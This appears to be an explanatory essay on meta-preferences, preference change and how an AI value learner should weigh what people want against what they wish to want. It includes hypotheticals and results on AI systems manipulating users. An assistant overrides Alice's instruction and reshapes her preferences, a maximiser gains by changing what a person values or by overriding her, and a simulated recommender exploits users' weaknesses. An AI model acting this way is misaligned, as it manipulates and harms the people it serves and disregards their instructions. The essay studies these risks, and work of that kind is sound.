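# Divergent preferences and meta-preferences: how persuasion and reflection change what people value, and what a value learner should aim at

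## Preferences, and preferences about preferences

People have preferences, including preferences about which preferences to have. A smoker may want a cigarette and wish that she did not want it. A man who finds opera dull may hope to love it one day. Philosophers and economists took up such cases in the 1970s, mainly to understand free will and the limits of economic models of choice. The same cases are now a problem for researchers in artificial intelligence (AI), who want to build systems that work out what people value and act on it. When a person's wants conflict with her wishes about those wants, such a system needs some rule for which to follow. The rule is hard to choose because other people, advertising, the AI system and the person's own thinking can change both her wants and her wishes about them.

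A *first-order preference* is a preference between states of the world or actions, such as wanting to smoke. Strictly speaking, a preference is a comparison. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually compare states of the world, while economists tend to compare bundles of goods. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) explains that psychologists similarly distinguish a preference, which compares alternatives, from a desire, which has a single object. The distinction matters little for the smoker, since the alternative to smoking is obvious.

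A *meta-preference* is a preference about which preferences to have, how strongly to have them, or how they may change. *Endorsement* is a person's approval or disapproval of one of her own preferences, based on her meta-preferences. A smoker who wishes she didn't crave cigarettes has a first-order preference for smoking, but her endorsement of it is negative.

### Frankfurt, Jeffrey and Sen

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt used addiction in 1971 to explain what distinguishes a person from other creatures. He noted that someone can want to do something without feeling anything, without knowing that she wants it, or while also wanting to refrain, so he used the word "will" for the desires that actually move her to act. A second-order desire is a desire to have some first-order desire. It becomes a "second-order volition" when she wants that first-order desire to be the one that moves her.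 *Frankfurt's Theory*, a university page on these definitions, includes his example of a second-order desire without a second-order volition. A psychologist who treats addicts might want to crave the drug, so as to understand her patients, but have no wish to take it.

Frankfurt's unwilling addict craves a drug but also wants to abstain. He wants to act on the desire to abstain, but he acts on the craving. The "wanton" addict has the same craving, and perhaps the same conflicting desire to abstain, but does not care which one he acts on. The willing addict is glad of his craving and would try to restore it if it faded. All three take the drug, so an observer who saw only that could not tell them apart.

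The philosopher Richard Jeffrey gave the idea a logical form in "Preference among Preferences", which appeared in The Journal of Philosophy (1974). He treated a preference as a statement that can itself stand on either side of another preference. Write S for smoking, N for not smoking, and ≻ for "ranks above". The unhappy smoker then has

S ≻ N and (N ≻ S) ≻ (S ≻ N).

She prefers smoking to not smoking, but she wishes she preferred not to smoke. These preferences don't contradict each other, because the first is about whether to smoke and the second is about which preference to have.

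A later objection to the model holds that, on plausible assumptions, even a minimally rational agent must prefer the first-order preferences she already has. The objection is easiest to see if preferences matter only because they cause actions. A smoker who ranks smoking above abstaining should expect that a preference for abstaining would make her smoke less, so she should prefer the preference she has. First-order and second-order preferences can still conflict if people also care about their preferences for reasons other than the actions they cause, and it seems plain that they do. For example, a man can be ashamed of a prejudice that he will never have occasion to act on.

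The economist Amartya Sen reached a similar structure. He objected that economists give each person one ranking of the alternatives and expect it to show her interests, her welfare, her idea of what should be done and her actual choices. He asked, "Can one preference ordering do all these things?" (quoted in the blog post *Sen on Economic Rationality*, 2006), and argued in *Rational Fools* (1977) that it cannot. He was thinking of commitment, his term for acting on a principle even though doing so does not improve one's own welfare. He distinguished this from sympathy, where other people's troubles make one's own life worse. To describe commitment, he proposed ranking the rankings themselves. Three actions, for example, can be ordered in six ways, and a meta-ranking ranks those six orders by merit.

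This allows for degrees, which the addict stories leave out. A smoker might think it best never to want a cigarette, second best to want one only at parties, and worst to want one all day. If she moves from the worst to the second best, she has improved by her own standards, even though she still has a preference she would rather not have.

### Kinds of meta-preference

Disapproving of a preference can mean wanting its opposite or wanting the preference not to count. Stuart Armstrong, who works on AI alignment (the attempt to make AI systems act as people want), illustrates this with three attitudes to body weight: "I want to be thin", "I want to be fat" and "I don't want to care about my weight". Let R be a score that is high when the person is slim. The first person endorses R, and the second endorses its opposite, −R. The third doesn't want R to count in her decisions, and would object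 to −R just as much. Armstrong models her disapproval as shrinking the weight on R towards zero, but never below it. An assistant choosing lunch would look for few calories for the first person and many for the second. For the third, it would ignore calories and choose by taste.

Many meta-preferences are also conditional. A person may want to accept a philosophical position if someone shows her a very good argument for it, or to abandon a cause if it leads to disaster. Some conditions are less admirable, as when someone wants to keep a belief against all evidence but drop it once most of his friends have. The distinction between conditional and unconditional is partly a matter of wording, because "I love chocolate" and "I love whatever tastes delicious, and chocolate does" can describe the same attitude. A conditional meta-preference usually leaves open who may bring the condition about.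 For example, someone who wants to change her mind when she meets a good argument has not yet said how she wants to respond to a speaker who can make bad arguments look good.

Meta-preferences about who or what may change a person address that gap. Franklin and colleagues call them "preference-change preferences" and treat them as a separate category because a person can be happy to have a preference but reject the way it came about. The man who hopes to love opera might welcome a patient friend with spare tickets but refuse hypnosis. He might also accept influence from the friend that he would resent from the opera house's marketing department.

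Meta-preferences can also be about other meta-preferences. People resolve moral dilemmas differently depending on their circumstances, who they are with and how the question is phrased, yet they also seem to want their ethics to be consistent. Franklin and colleagues suggest treating this wish for consistency as a third-order preference.

It is less clear what it means to have a meta-preference. In a short talk, *Meta-Preferences Are Weird*, Steiner considers what it could mean for a smoker to want to quit. It might mean that she would take a pill that stopped her smoking if offered one, that she has certain feelings and ways of talking, or that, if she were helping to train a very capable AI system, she would change its code so that it did not count smoking among her real preferences. Steiner thinks that these share a pattern but no common essence, and that a meta-preference, like any other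 preference, is a pattern in behaviour and thought.

That seems right, but it means the signs can disagree. A smoker might talk for years about quitting and still turn down the pill, perhaps because she has learned that quitting is the respectable thing to want. An observer would then infer a meta-preference from what she says but not from her choice about the pill. The pattern also changes as she does, since, as Steiner notes, an action that changes her preferences will probably change her meta-preferences too.

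### Two conflicts that look similar

Economists' "two-selves" models treat trouble like the smoker's as a clash between wanting pleasure now and wanting health later, in which a present self restricts a future self's choices. George (1998), in *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences*, argues that these models justify obeying the present self only when the future self has clearly lost the ability to act rationally. George instead judges such restrictions by how the person ranks her preferences, regardless of when she has them. On this view, ruling out certain future choices leaves her better off if doing so changes her preferences in a way she prefers.

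Conflicts between short-term and long-term wants often occur together with conflicts between preferences and meta-preferences, because a person may have a meta-preference about which want should win. But each also occurs without the other. Someone torn between a holiday this summer and a larger pension may be content to want both. And a meta-preference can support the short-term want, as when a man who works every weekend wishes he cared less about his career and more about an afternoon in the park.

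Uncertainty about facts can also look like a divided will. A diner who orders the fish without knowing that it has gone off does not have a divided will. If she is told, she orders something else, but her tastes have not changed. A rough test is whether the conflict would disappear if the person knew everything relevant. An unwilling addict may know everything about the drug and its effects on her and still be divided. The test is only rough because learning a fact can also change what a person cares about. Someone who visits a slaughterhouse may come away with new information, a new preference, or both, and may be unable to say which.

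### Persuasion, reflection and manipulation

*Reflection* is revising one's preferences by thinking, gathering information and weighing arguments. *Persuasion* is changing what someone believes or wants through communication, whether or not the means are acceptable. The two often overlap, because much reflection starts with something another person said. *Manipulation* is a kind of influence that people consider unacceptable, though they disagree about why.

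Franklin and colleagues collect several proposals for identifying objectionable influence. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein regards influence as manipulative when it does not engage a person's capacity for reflective choice. The philosopher Ben Colburn objects to subliminal or unconscious influence because a person who was unaware of the process cannot correctly understand why she has the resulting preference. The economist Richard Thaler worries about whose interests the influence serves, and uses the word "sludge" for techniques that steer people against their own interests. These tests can give different results for the same case. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet works largely through disgust, so it arguably fails Sunstein's test. But the smoker knows what the picture is doing to her, and if she wants to quit, it serves her own aim.

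David George saw early that outsiders can profit by creating wants that people would rather not have. In *Preference Pollution*, George (2001) used the standard economic definition of efficiency to argue that markets shape tastes poorly because they ignore people's desires about their desires. The title suggests a comparison with a factory that does not pay for its smoke. In an article of the same year, *Unpreferred Preferences*, George (2001) attributed the problem to missing property rights. Nobody recognises a person as the owner of her own preferences, so she cannot charge a firm for giving her a worse one. Markets therefore change preferences for the worse too often and for the better too seldom, and George is explicit that the person herself judges which changes are better or worse. His book applies the argument to gambling, consumer credit, entertainment and sexual behaviour.

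George's case rests mainly on incentives. A casino gains when a customer comes to want to gamble, whether or not the customer wants to be a gambler, so it has a reason to encourage that desire. How far firms succeed in changing what people want is a separate empirical question.

### Value learning, and the case of Alice

*Value learning* means having an AI system infer what people value and act on it, instead of giving it a fixed goal. The evidence might be choices, ratings or plain statements. The system often represents what it infers as a *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the person, such as 8 for a quiet evening and 3 for a noisy one. It then looks for the actions that it expects to bring the highest total over time. The *target* of value learning is the preferences, judgements or rules that the system has to get right.

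Meta-preferences are easy to miss in this process. Recommender systems, which choose what to show the users of a platform, learn mostly from behaviour, and Franklin and colleagues report that developers have largely dropped ratings because ratings predict behaviour less well. But the smoker's purchases could mean that she likes smoking and acts sensibly on it, or that she wants to stop and keeps failing. More purchase data will not show which is true. Franklin and colleagues cite a formal result by Armstrong and Sören Mindermann from 2018 that nobody can learn both an agent's preferences and its degree of rationality from observation alone without normative assumptions, which here means assumptions about what should count as a preference and what as a mistake. Asking the smoker would help, but people do not always report their preferences honestly, and the phrasing of a question can influence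 the answer.

A further difficulty is that preferences change over time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, observe that existing alignment techniques model a person with a single, fixed reward function. They introduce the problem with Alice, a user with health issues who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

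We can't tell from the description what has happened to Alice. Perhaps this is the craving she foresaw, and her first request turned a meta-preference into an instruction not to act on it. Perhaps a doctor has told her that her health is fine, in which case the facts have changed but her values may be the same. Or she may have thought it over and decided she had been too strict with herself. A good human friend would try to find out which. Carroll and colleagues' model does not separate these possibilities, because it groups a person's preferences, beliefs and emotions together as her "cognitive state".

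In the second half of the story, the assistant influences Alice. Suppose its developers trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health leads to higher satisfaction than continually encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her first request and supports the unhealthy eating. In the end Alice is satisfied, and Carroll and colleagues stress that she is not pretending. "Final Alice" endorses what the assistant did to her, although "Initial Alice" might have found the outcome horrifying and called the influence manipulative.

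The assistant cannot avoid the issue by asking Alice whether she approves, because its conduct has helped shape the preferences behind her answer. If it had kept to the original instruction, Alice might have come to like vegetables and feel grateful for the refusals, and she would have approved of that outcome too. Armstrong uses the term "preference divergence point" for a choice that determines which of two clearly different reward functions a person will come to have.

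There are four main views on what the assistant should aim at. The first is that it should aim at Alice's meta-preferences, so her wish not to want fast food affects how much her desire for it should count. The second is that it should aim at what she would want after reflecting better than she has had the time or information to do. The third is that it should aim at the preferences she actually has at some time, and defenders of this view have to say which time. The fourth sets limits on how the assistant may influence her, instead of giving it a target of this kind.

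## How an outside choice can decide what someone comes to value

Stuart Armstrong introduced the preference divergence point in a short 2017 post, *Divergent preferences and meta-preferences*. The argument starts with an AI system that does either A or not-A, after which a person does either B or not-B. Her choice depends on the system's, which may or may not be a problem.

An outside choice usually changes someone's circumstances without changing her preferences. If a robot hands her one shoe, left or right, she adds the other. If it doesn't offer her a drink, she may go and look for one. If it gives her money, she may buy something large. In each case, a single reward function explains what she does, whichever choice the robot makes. She likes matching shoes, needs a certain amount to drink, or values what the money can buy.

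Armstrong then lists cases that might be problems. The system causes someone to fall in love with X, who lives in Norway, or with Y, who lives in Portugal, and she moves to that person's country. It recommends a subject to study, and she chooses a profession to match. It lets someone conceive a child, which affects whether he keeps up his old hobbies and friendships. The list goes as far as coercive brain surgery, extreme manipulation, and a heroin injection that leaves a person wanting more. Here it becomes hard to say that the system is helping with a goal the person already had. For example, a woman who has moved to Norway to be with X does not think of moving to Portugal to be with Y as another way of getting the same thing.

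Let R_A be the reward function she will have if the system does A, and R_notA the one she will have if it doesn't. The system's choice is a preference divergence point if R_A and R_notA are sufficiently distinct. Armstrong doesn't specify how distinct they must be.

The two functions can also share a common part:

R_A = R′ + R′_A and R_notA = R′ + R′_notA.

R′ might include her health, her friends and seeing her parents, all of which she cares about whether she loves X or Y. Armstrong still counts this as a divergence point if the parts that differ are important in her later decisions. He suggests measuring their importance by how much of R′ she would sacrifice for them. Coming to love X would easily count if she would leave her parents and friends for X, but finding a new favourite director at a film festival probably wouldn't. Armstrong admits that the measure is hazy, and the choice of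 profession might or might not count.

### A weight that behaviour does not show

One might try to remove the problem by giving the woman a single, larger reward function that covers both outcomes. Let I_A be 1 if the system does A and 0 if it does not. Her reward function could then be I_A·R_A + (1 − I_A)·R_notA, which means that she values life with X if she fell in love with X and life with Y if she fell in love with Y. This fits everything she does. Unfortunately, so does every function of the form

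R(μ) = I_A·R_A + μ(1 − I_A)·R_notA,

where μ is any positive number.

If the system does A, I_A is 1, the second term disappears, and she acts on R_A whatever μ is. If the system does not-A, the first term disappears and she acts on μ·R_notA. Multiplying every score by the same positive number doesn't change which option scores highest. If B scores 4 and not-B scores 1, then with μ = 3 they score 12 and 3, and she does B either way. Her choices between gambles wouldn't reveal μ either, because μ multiplies their average scores too. Her choices would reveal μ only if she chose between the two branches, but the system makes that choice for her.

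For a system that maximises R(μ), though, μ can determine whether it does A or not-A. If R_A can reach 10 and R_notA can reach 4, doing A yields 10 and doing not-A yields 4μ. The system therefore does A if μ is below 2.5 and not-A if μ is above 2.5, and nothing the woman does afterwards can show that it used the wrong μ.

Setting μ to 1 isn't neutral, because the 10 and the 4 come from different scales. A programmer who tripled every score in R_notA would describe exactly the same behaviour, but with μ = 1, not-A would then yield 12 and the system would choose it. The difficulty resembles that of comparing two people's happiness, except that here both people are versions of her.

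Armstrong calls this unsafe, especially when one of the preferences is much easier to satisfy. For example, a system's choice might turn someone into either a contented watcher of daytime television or an aspiring novelist. Television is much easier to supply than great novels, so for many values of μ the system scores higher by making her want television. Armstrong proposes that at a divergence point the system should explicitly consult the person's meta-preferences. If she has a preference about which person to become, it can supply the missing weight.

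### The same problem one level up

The remedy works only if the system has not already influenced her meta-preferences. Suppose the system earlier does either Z or not-Z, and her meta-preferences then set μ to 1 after Z or to 5 after not-Z.

| Earlier act | Weight μ | Score from A | Score from not-A | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| not-Z | 5 | 10 | 20 | 20 |

A maximiser therefore does not-Z and then not-A, for a score of 20. But by the standard of R_notA, the woman's life is no better than it would have been with μ at 1. It still rates 4, and the score is 20 only because the system has multiplied that 4 by 5.

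The result also depends on whether the weights have to add up to 1. If they do, the weights on R_A and R_notA after Z are 1/2 and 1/2, so the best score is 5, from A. After not-Z they are 1/6 and 5/6, so the best score is about 3.3, from not-A. Her meta-preferences are the same as before, since they still favour A after Z and not-A after not-Z. But the maximiser now picks Z, so a convention for writing the weights has determined what she comes to value.

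Armstrong calls Z a possible "meta-preference divergence point", where her meta-meta-preferences become relevant. These would have to determine how strongly she should want to be one person or the other. But an earlier act could have shaped them too, in which case the same calculation would apply one level higher. The formula gives no reason to stop at any particular level.

People probably do stop forming preferences about their preferences at some point. Armstrong doubts that most people have articulated preferences beyond about two levels, and few conversations seem to reach a third. This ends the regress in practice but doesn't solve the problem, because at the top level a person has no further preference to consult. Whatever influenced her last articulated preference then determines the outcome.

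### Creating, filling in and shifting

Outside influence can create a preference, fill in an unformed one, or change the meta-preference a person uses to judge their other preferences. A safeguard against one of these effects may do nothing about another.

The heroin injection creates a preference, and so would a pill imagined by the philosopher Richard Arneson, which instantly replaces all of someone's desires at no cost. In the version in *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, the pill would turn a married philosopher who likes mountain biking into a happy, obsessive reader of science who abandons his spouse, friends and bicycle. As with Alice, his later satisfaction would be little evidence of whether the change was good, but a system that respected his existing preferences could at least ask him before he swallowed the pill, and he might well refuse.

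Asking people what they prefer is less useful when they haven't yet formed a preference. Armstrong imagines someone who has never thought much about liposuction. If she first hears about it in a description that begins "lazy people can cheat by...", she will come to oppose it. If the description begins "efficient people can optimise by...", she won't object. Neither description has to include a false statement, and she had no earlier view for the system to override, so a rule against changing her existing preferences would permit both. If the system said nothing, she would get her opinion from whoever mentioned the subject next. Armstrong's method for combining preferences tries to use the views she would form without undue influence from the system, which requires a standard for what is undue.

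*Humans are not agents* describes a case where the influence is on a meta-preference. A man does not want to live past a hundred. But each year he wants to survive until the next one, and he predictably always will want to. These preferences conflict, and he has no settled view about which should win. Someone who manages his diary must send him to one of two philosophers. Professor R. T. Long will advise him to follow his long-term preference, and Paul Kurtz his short-term ones. He will argue for a while, then accept the advice he gets and never change his mind, whoever he meets later.

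The man keeps the same two preferences, but he now ranks them differently, and that is enough to decide whether an assistant should help him live to 101. The diary manager cannot avoid responsibility by doing nothing, because the example requires the man to meet someone. One could tell the man that his view will depend on the appointment and ask what he makes of that. This would be honest and might prompt a better judgement. But someone would still have to describe the two philosophers to him, and the liposuction example suggests that the description could matter as much as the meeting.

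Real cases will often combine the three. A recommendation to study law may give a student her first opinion about the profession, lead her to make friends who want to be partners in a firm, and change how much she thinks ambition should matter compared with leisure. It would be hard to tell which effect came first.

### Natural and pieced-together preferences

A sceptic could reply that the woman who loves X or Y has a single, conditional preference. Armstrong answers with the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue". Something is grue if people first examine it before a certain future date and find it green, or if they don't examine it by then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the evidence does not rule out that all emeralds are grue. "Grue" seems artificial, but someone who grew up with "grue" and its mirror image, "bleen", would need a date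 to define "green" and might think "green" was the artificial one.

The reward function that includes I_A is a patchwork of the same kind. It fits the woman's behaviour as well as a "natural" reward such as valuing pleasure does, and Armstrong concludes that logic alone cannot distinguish the two. So we cannot tell from preferences and behaviour alone whether the system served one lasting set of values or replaced one set with another.

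*Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* illustrates this with a machine that has almost no psychology. It presses button 0 until an observer presses a switch, then presses button 1 until the observer presses the switch again, and so on. Three different accounts of what the machine wants each predict every button press. It may want to press button 0, with the switch acting like coercive brain surgery. It may want to press button 1, with the switch freeing it from a tedious social obligation. Or it may always do what it wants, with the switch changing which button gives it pleasure.

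In the discussion below the post, a reader compares the machine to a retractable pen and asks why anyone should think it has preferences. The objection is fair for the machine, but the reply is that many human values, particularly ones that people have not examined much, are similarly swayed by considerations that may or may not be relevant to them. The man with the two philosophers fits that description.

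In 2017 Armstrong still thought that natural rewards could be distinguished from patchworks in practice, in terms of learning and computational complexity, even if logic could not separate them. That suggests looking for the simplest explanation of what someone does. His work with Sören Mindermann examined a more general form of this idea, with discouraging results.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the right values

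*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017; presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018) models a person as a reward function, R, and a "planner", p, which turns a reward function into behaviour and contains all her rationality, biases and mistakes. Her "policy", π, is her behaviour in every possible situation. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her policy if p(R) = π. The paper makes the generous assumption that the observer already knows π perfectly, so more observation cannot help.

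Without further assumptions, any reward function is possible, because it fits π perfectly when paired with a planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a theorem showing that an AI system can't hedge very well against not knowing which reward function is correct. "Regret" here is how far a course of action falls short of the best one, as measured by the true reward function. Whatever the system does, its regret is at least half the worst possible for some reward function.

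The usual response in science is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then construct three absurd pairs that are nearly as simple as any pair can be. Applied to the smoker who wishes she could quit, the pairs look like this:

| Planner | Reward function | What it would mean for the smoker |
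|---|---|---|
| Produces her actual behaviour for any reward | 0 for everything | She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She wants to do exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | She dislikes everything she does and always does it anyway |

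The three absurd pairs are close to as simple as a compatible pair can be. Applying the planner to the reward function turns any compatible pair into the smoker's policy. That instruction is brief, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, and each absurd pair needs only the policy and a few extra lines of code. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since one could design a language in which the right pair had a one-character name. Simplicity still fails to identify the right pair if we count the program's running time as well as its length.

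Another construction works even on sensible pairs. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of the reward function it receives and then does what p would do. The pair (−p, −R) produces the same behaviour as (p, R) because the minus signs cancel. For example, if the sensible account is that a man likes quiet evenings and is fairly good at arranging them, the reversed account is that he hates quiet evenings and is fairly good at acting against his own preferences. The two accounts are about equally long, and the true one is not guaranteed to be shorter.

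Armstrong and Mindermann also claim that the sensible pair is more complicated than the absurd ones, but they call this a conjecture and support it with mostly qualitative arguments. A sensible account has to include how strongly each bias affects a person in each situation. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also differ between cultures, between people, and in the same person when the order of the questions changes. Centuries of work on rationality have produced no simple method for separating what people want from their mistakes.

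This is the weakest part of the case. These points show that a sensible account would be complicated, but human behaviour is complicated too. The argument depends on whether the sensible account is longer than the shortest program for the behaviour. If brains contained something like a planner acting on a reward function, the sensible pair of planner and reward function might be the shortest way to generate what people do. I think brains are unlikely to be organised that way.

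 The reversed pair is a problem even if they are, because that construction applies to every pair.

The result also weakens the 2017 definition, because a system needs both R_A and R_notA to recognise a divergence point, and it cannot infer either from behaviour without assumptions about which actions are mistakes.

Armstrong and Mindermann show in an appendix how this could encourage manipulation. Suppose a system can override a woman's behaviour so that she perfectly pursues a reward function of the system's choosing. Afterwards, one account is that her values are unchanged and the system has forced her to act against them. Another is that she has a "twisted" reward function, a patchwork that equals her old one if the system leaves her alone and the new one if it doesn't. A system that assigns the twisted account even a small probability may gain by overriding her. For example, suppose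 her old reward function can reach 1, the new one can reach 100, and pursuing the new one still scores 0.9 on the old one. If the twisted account has a probability of 1%, overriding her has an expected score of 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 0.9, or about 1.89, compared with 1 for leaving her alone.

They propose to define an override as an action that puts a person in a situation where her behaviour leads to high regret by her own reward function. This definition covers the heroin injection, if one has the right reward function. But it also covers too much, because it has no natural default. A system that merely fails to make someone perfectly rational also counts as overriding her.

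### Assumptions that would help

Researchers have tried several kinds of normative assumption, most commonly that people are roughly rational. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour, often assumes that people usually choose the better option, that their mistakes are random, and that worse mistakes are rarer.

According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even this does not identify a unique reward function without a normalisation (a convention or known value that fixes the scale), because different reward functions can produce the same choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that it would be enough for the observer to know a way of behaving whose expected reward is exactly zero in every situation. Sitting still might qualify, although people can find it unpleasant.

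In principle, an observer who knows how often someone makes random mistakes could also estimate μ from the consistency of her choices after not-A. If she makes fewer mistakes when more is at stake, a larger μ should make those choices more consistent. But this treats consistency as a measure of how much a preference should count. A person with a severe heroin addiction may choose heroin very consistently, and few people would conclude from this that the system was right to inject her.

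Another approach, in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026), considers an observer watching someone who is still finding out what she likes as she chooses. If the only assumption is that her average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero, the observer can learn which option is best for her but is not generally guaranteed to learn how much better it is. If the assumptions are instead that her estimates converge on the truth and that her choices have a known level of randomness, the observer can recover the rewards themselves, given a suitable normalisation.

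Both results rely on the assumption that her true reward function stays fixed while she learns about it. This is reasonable if she tries several genres of film and discovers that she likes thrillers, but less reasonable if a recommender system has shown her little except thrillers for a year. Her choices might look the same in both cases, and under this assumption they all count as discovery.

One could also look at how the person's brain reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who calls a bet, either because she wants to win money or because she wants to lose to an opponent she hopes to seduce. In the first case she calls because she expects to win, judging by her cards, and in the second because she expects to lose, judging by her opponent's manner. Someone who could read these different calculations might be able to tell which she wanted. But they would need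 to know what each part of the calculation means, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled the way a programmer can label a variable "chance of winning".

That leaves the assumptions people already make about each other. Most people agree that the social security digits produced a bias rather than revealing a deep concern with numbers. They also take a red face and shouted insults as signs of anger. These judgements are useful because they are widely shared, and a system could learn many of them from examples. They are less helpful at a divergence point, where sensible people disagree about whether a new love, a religious conversion or a change of career has revealed someone's values or replaced them.

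### Learning people's weaknesses along with their values

A system that must separate preferences from mistakes has to learn something about the mistakes. In *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, Gorman and Armstrong (2022) used a simulated video recommender to show why this is risky.

Each day the recommender picks one of 1,000 randomly generated videos, and it succeeds if the user watches the whole video. Every video has five features that relate to preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five that relate to irrationalities, such as cliffhangers. Each user has five matching preferences and five matching weaknesses. Let Δ_R be the distance between the video and the user's preferences, and Δ_p the distance between the video's tricks and the user's weaknesses. The probability that the user watches to the end is

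e^(−Δ_R² − Δ_p²).

A good match on either side therefore makes her more likely to watch. But the video's value to her, 10 − 100Δ_R², depends only on the preferences. Zero is the value of whatever else she would have done with the time, so watching is worthwhile only if Δ_R² is below 0.1.

A small example shows the conflict. Suppose one video has Δ_R² = 0.05 and Δ_p² = 0.5. She has a 58% chance of finishing it, and it is worth 5 to her. A second video has Δ_R² = 0.2 and Δ_p² = 0.05. She has a 78% chance of finishing it, and it is worth −10 to her. The recommender picks the second video.

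Gorman and Armstrong compared recommenders that began with different knowledge and averaged the results over 150 simulated users. When the recommender knew both their preferences and their weaknesses, users finished about 77% of its videos, but their average reward was about −2.4. When it always chose the video closest to their preferences, users watched only about 46% of its videos, but their average reward was about +3.

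Among the recommenders that maximised viewing, one that started out knowing only the user's preferences did the least harm, but users did worse as it learned their weaknesses. One that started out knowing only the weaknesses did the most harm at first and improved as it learned what users liked. All of these systems kept learning from what users watched, so they all moved towards the −2.4 of the system that knew everything. That system's knowledge of what users valued did not protect them, because its goal was to maximise viewing.

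The numbers depend on the model's formulas, and with a less demanding threshold than 0.1, users could have ended up better off. The model also gives each user fixed preferences, so it contains no divergence point, and the recommender only exploits weaknesses that users already have. A recommender that could also change users' preferences would have another way to raise its score.

Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI system should learn values directly instead of learning biases and deducing values from behaviour. That would be safer in their model, but it is hard to reconcile with Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour is evidence about values only when combined with some account of people's mistakes. The wrong system could use that account to exploit people. Gorman and Armstrong suggest supplying normative assumptions as labelled examples, and they count some meta-preferences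 among these assumptions, such as a person's wish to lose her unconscious prejudices.

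## The view that meta-preferences should decide

An assistant that has to weigh Alice's wish to eat well against her wish for fast food needs a rule. Its designers could invent one or borrow one from a moral theory, but defenders of meta-preferences think the rule should come from Alice. She already has opinions about which of her wants should count, so the assistant should learn those opinions and apply them.

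This view assumes only that Alice is a better judge than the alternatives, not that she knows herself perfectly. The designers have never met her. Moral philosophers have thought harder about value than she has, but they disagree, and building in one philosopher's theory would impose it on everyone who rejects it. Alice has lived with both wants and knows how each affects her life. If she holds a moral theory or cares a great deal about being consistent, that is itself a meta-preference, and the assistant will take it into account, but it won't require either of her.

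The view also explains a distinction most people would want to make. Suppose two men come to love opera after a year of recommendations from the same service. One had hoped to, and the other had dreaded it because he didn't want to become like his opera-loving father. Their behaviour changed in the same way and both now enjoy opera, so only their earlier wishes about their own tastes explain why the service did the first man a favour but overstepped with the second.

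A more technical argument for this view starts from Armstrong and Mindermann's result, which implies that a value learner needs some assumptions about which of a person's actions are mistakes. Taking those assumptions from the person herself, as far as possible, seems less presumptuous than making them up.

### Partial preferences and their synthesis

Stuart Armstrong has worked the view out in most detail, first in *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018) and then in a research agenda the following year. He wants to give each person a single reward function that is "adequate" rather than elegant. An adequate function must not lead to an outcome she would now consider a disaster, and any value or meta-preference she holds strongly must strongly influence it, unless her other values point strongly the other way. Armstrong thinks elegant theories are usually elegant because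 they leave things out. For example, a theory on which only pleasure matters does little for someone who would rather know an unpleasant truth.

Armstrong builds the reward function from "partial preferences". In an interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), he gives the example of someone who is going to the cinema and would like to bring a friend. She pictures the evening with and without the friend, and judges one better. The picture leaves out nearly everything else in the world, so we can't infer from her judgement what she would want in other circumstances. But the judgement is definite and has a strength. Armstrong locates preferences in these mental pictures instead of in what people do or say. If a politician's speech differs from what he privately pictures as the better outcome, Armstrong takes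 the picture as his preference.

This avoids the impossibility result, which concerned behaviour. It is still an assumption, and Armstrong admits that nothing in nature requires it. The pictures also have to be found in the brain. He suggests testing each guess by its predictions. If a pattern of activity supposedly stands for hunger but appears only when people are having sex, for example, the guess is wrong. He considers finding the pictures the more important half of the project, although people tend to have stronger opinions about the other half.

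In that other half, the system groups similar partial preferences, extends them to cases the person never considered, puts them on a common scale and combines them. It adds up preferences about the world, such as wanting the economy to grow, but Armstrong treats preferences about one's own identity differently because he thinks they are more fragile. Suppose a woman wants to be honest and generous. In one possible life she scores 10 for honesty and 1 for generosity, and in another she scores 5 for each. Adding the scores favours the first life by 11 to 10. Armstrong's rule for identity stays closer to the lower score, so it favours the second life, where she doesn't give up most of her generosity to become more honest.

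Under these default rules, a long-term wish to be thin doesn't automatically beat a wish for the slice of cake on the table. But many people think their long-term wishes should count for more, and for them the system would give those wishes more weight. A strong enough meta-preference can also change the rules for combining preferences.

Armstrong would rather leave a person's preferences inconsistent than have her refine them until they all agree. Someone who cared about nothing would also have no conflicting preferences, and a process aimed only at consistency could take a person far from her original preferences.

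### Bacon and slimness

Armstrong's main example in 2018 was a person who likes bacon and wants to keep slim. Let R_b be 1 if she always indulges and 0 if she never does, and let R_s be the reverse. Each value v that she might accept gets a weight w(v), from 0 to 100, for how strongly she accepts it. It also gets an endorsement θ(v, R), from −1 to 1, for how far accepting it means approving or disapproving of the reward R. The weight on a reward is then

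max(0, sum over v of w(v) × θ(v, R)).

Armstrong doesn't specify the numbers, so suppose "I like eating bacon" has a weight of 40, "I want to keep slim" has a weight of 60, and each fully endorses its own reward. Suppose also that eating bacon only on Sundays gives her half the pleasure and keeps her almost as slim, so that R_b is 0.5 and R_s is 0.9. The third column of the table shows that eating bacon only on Sundays scores highest.

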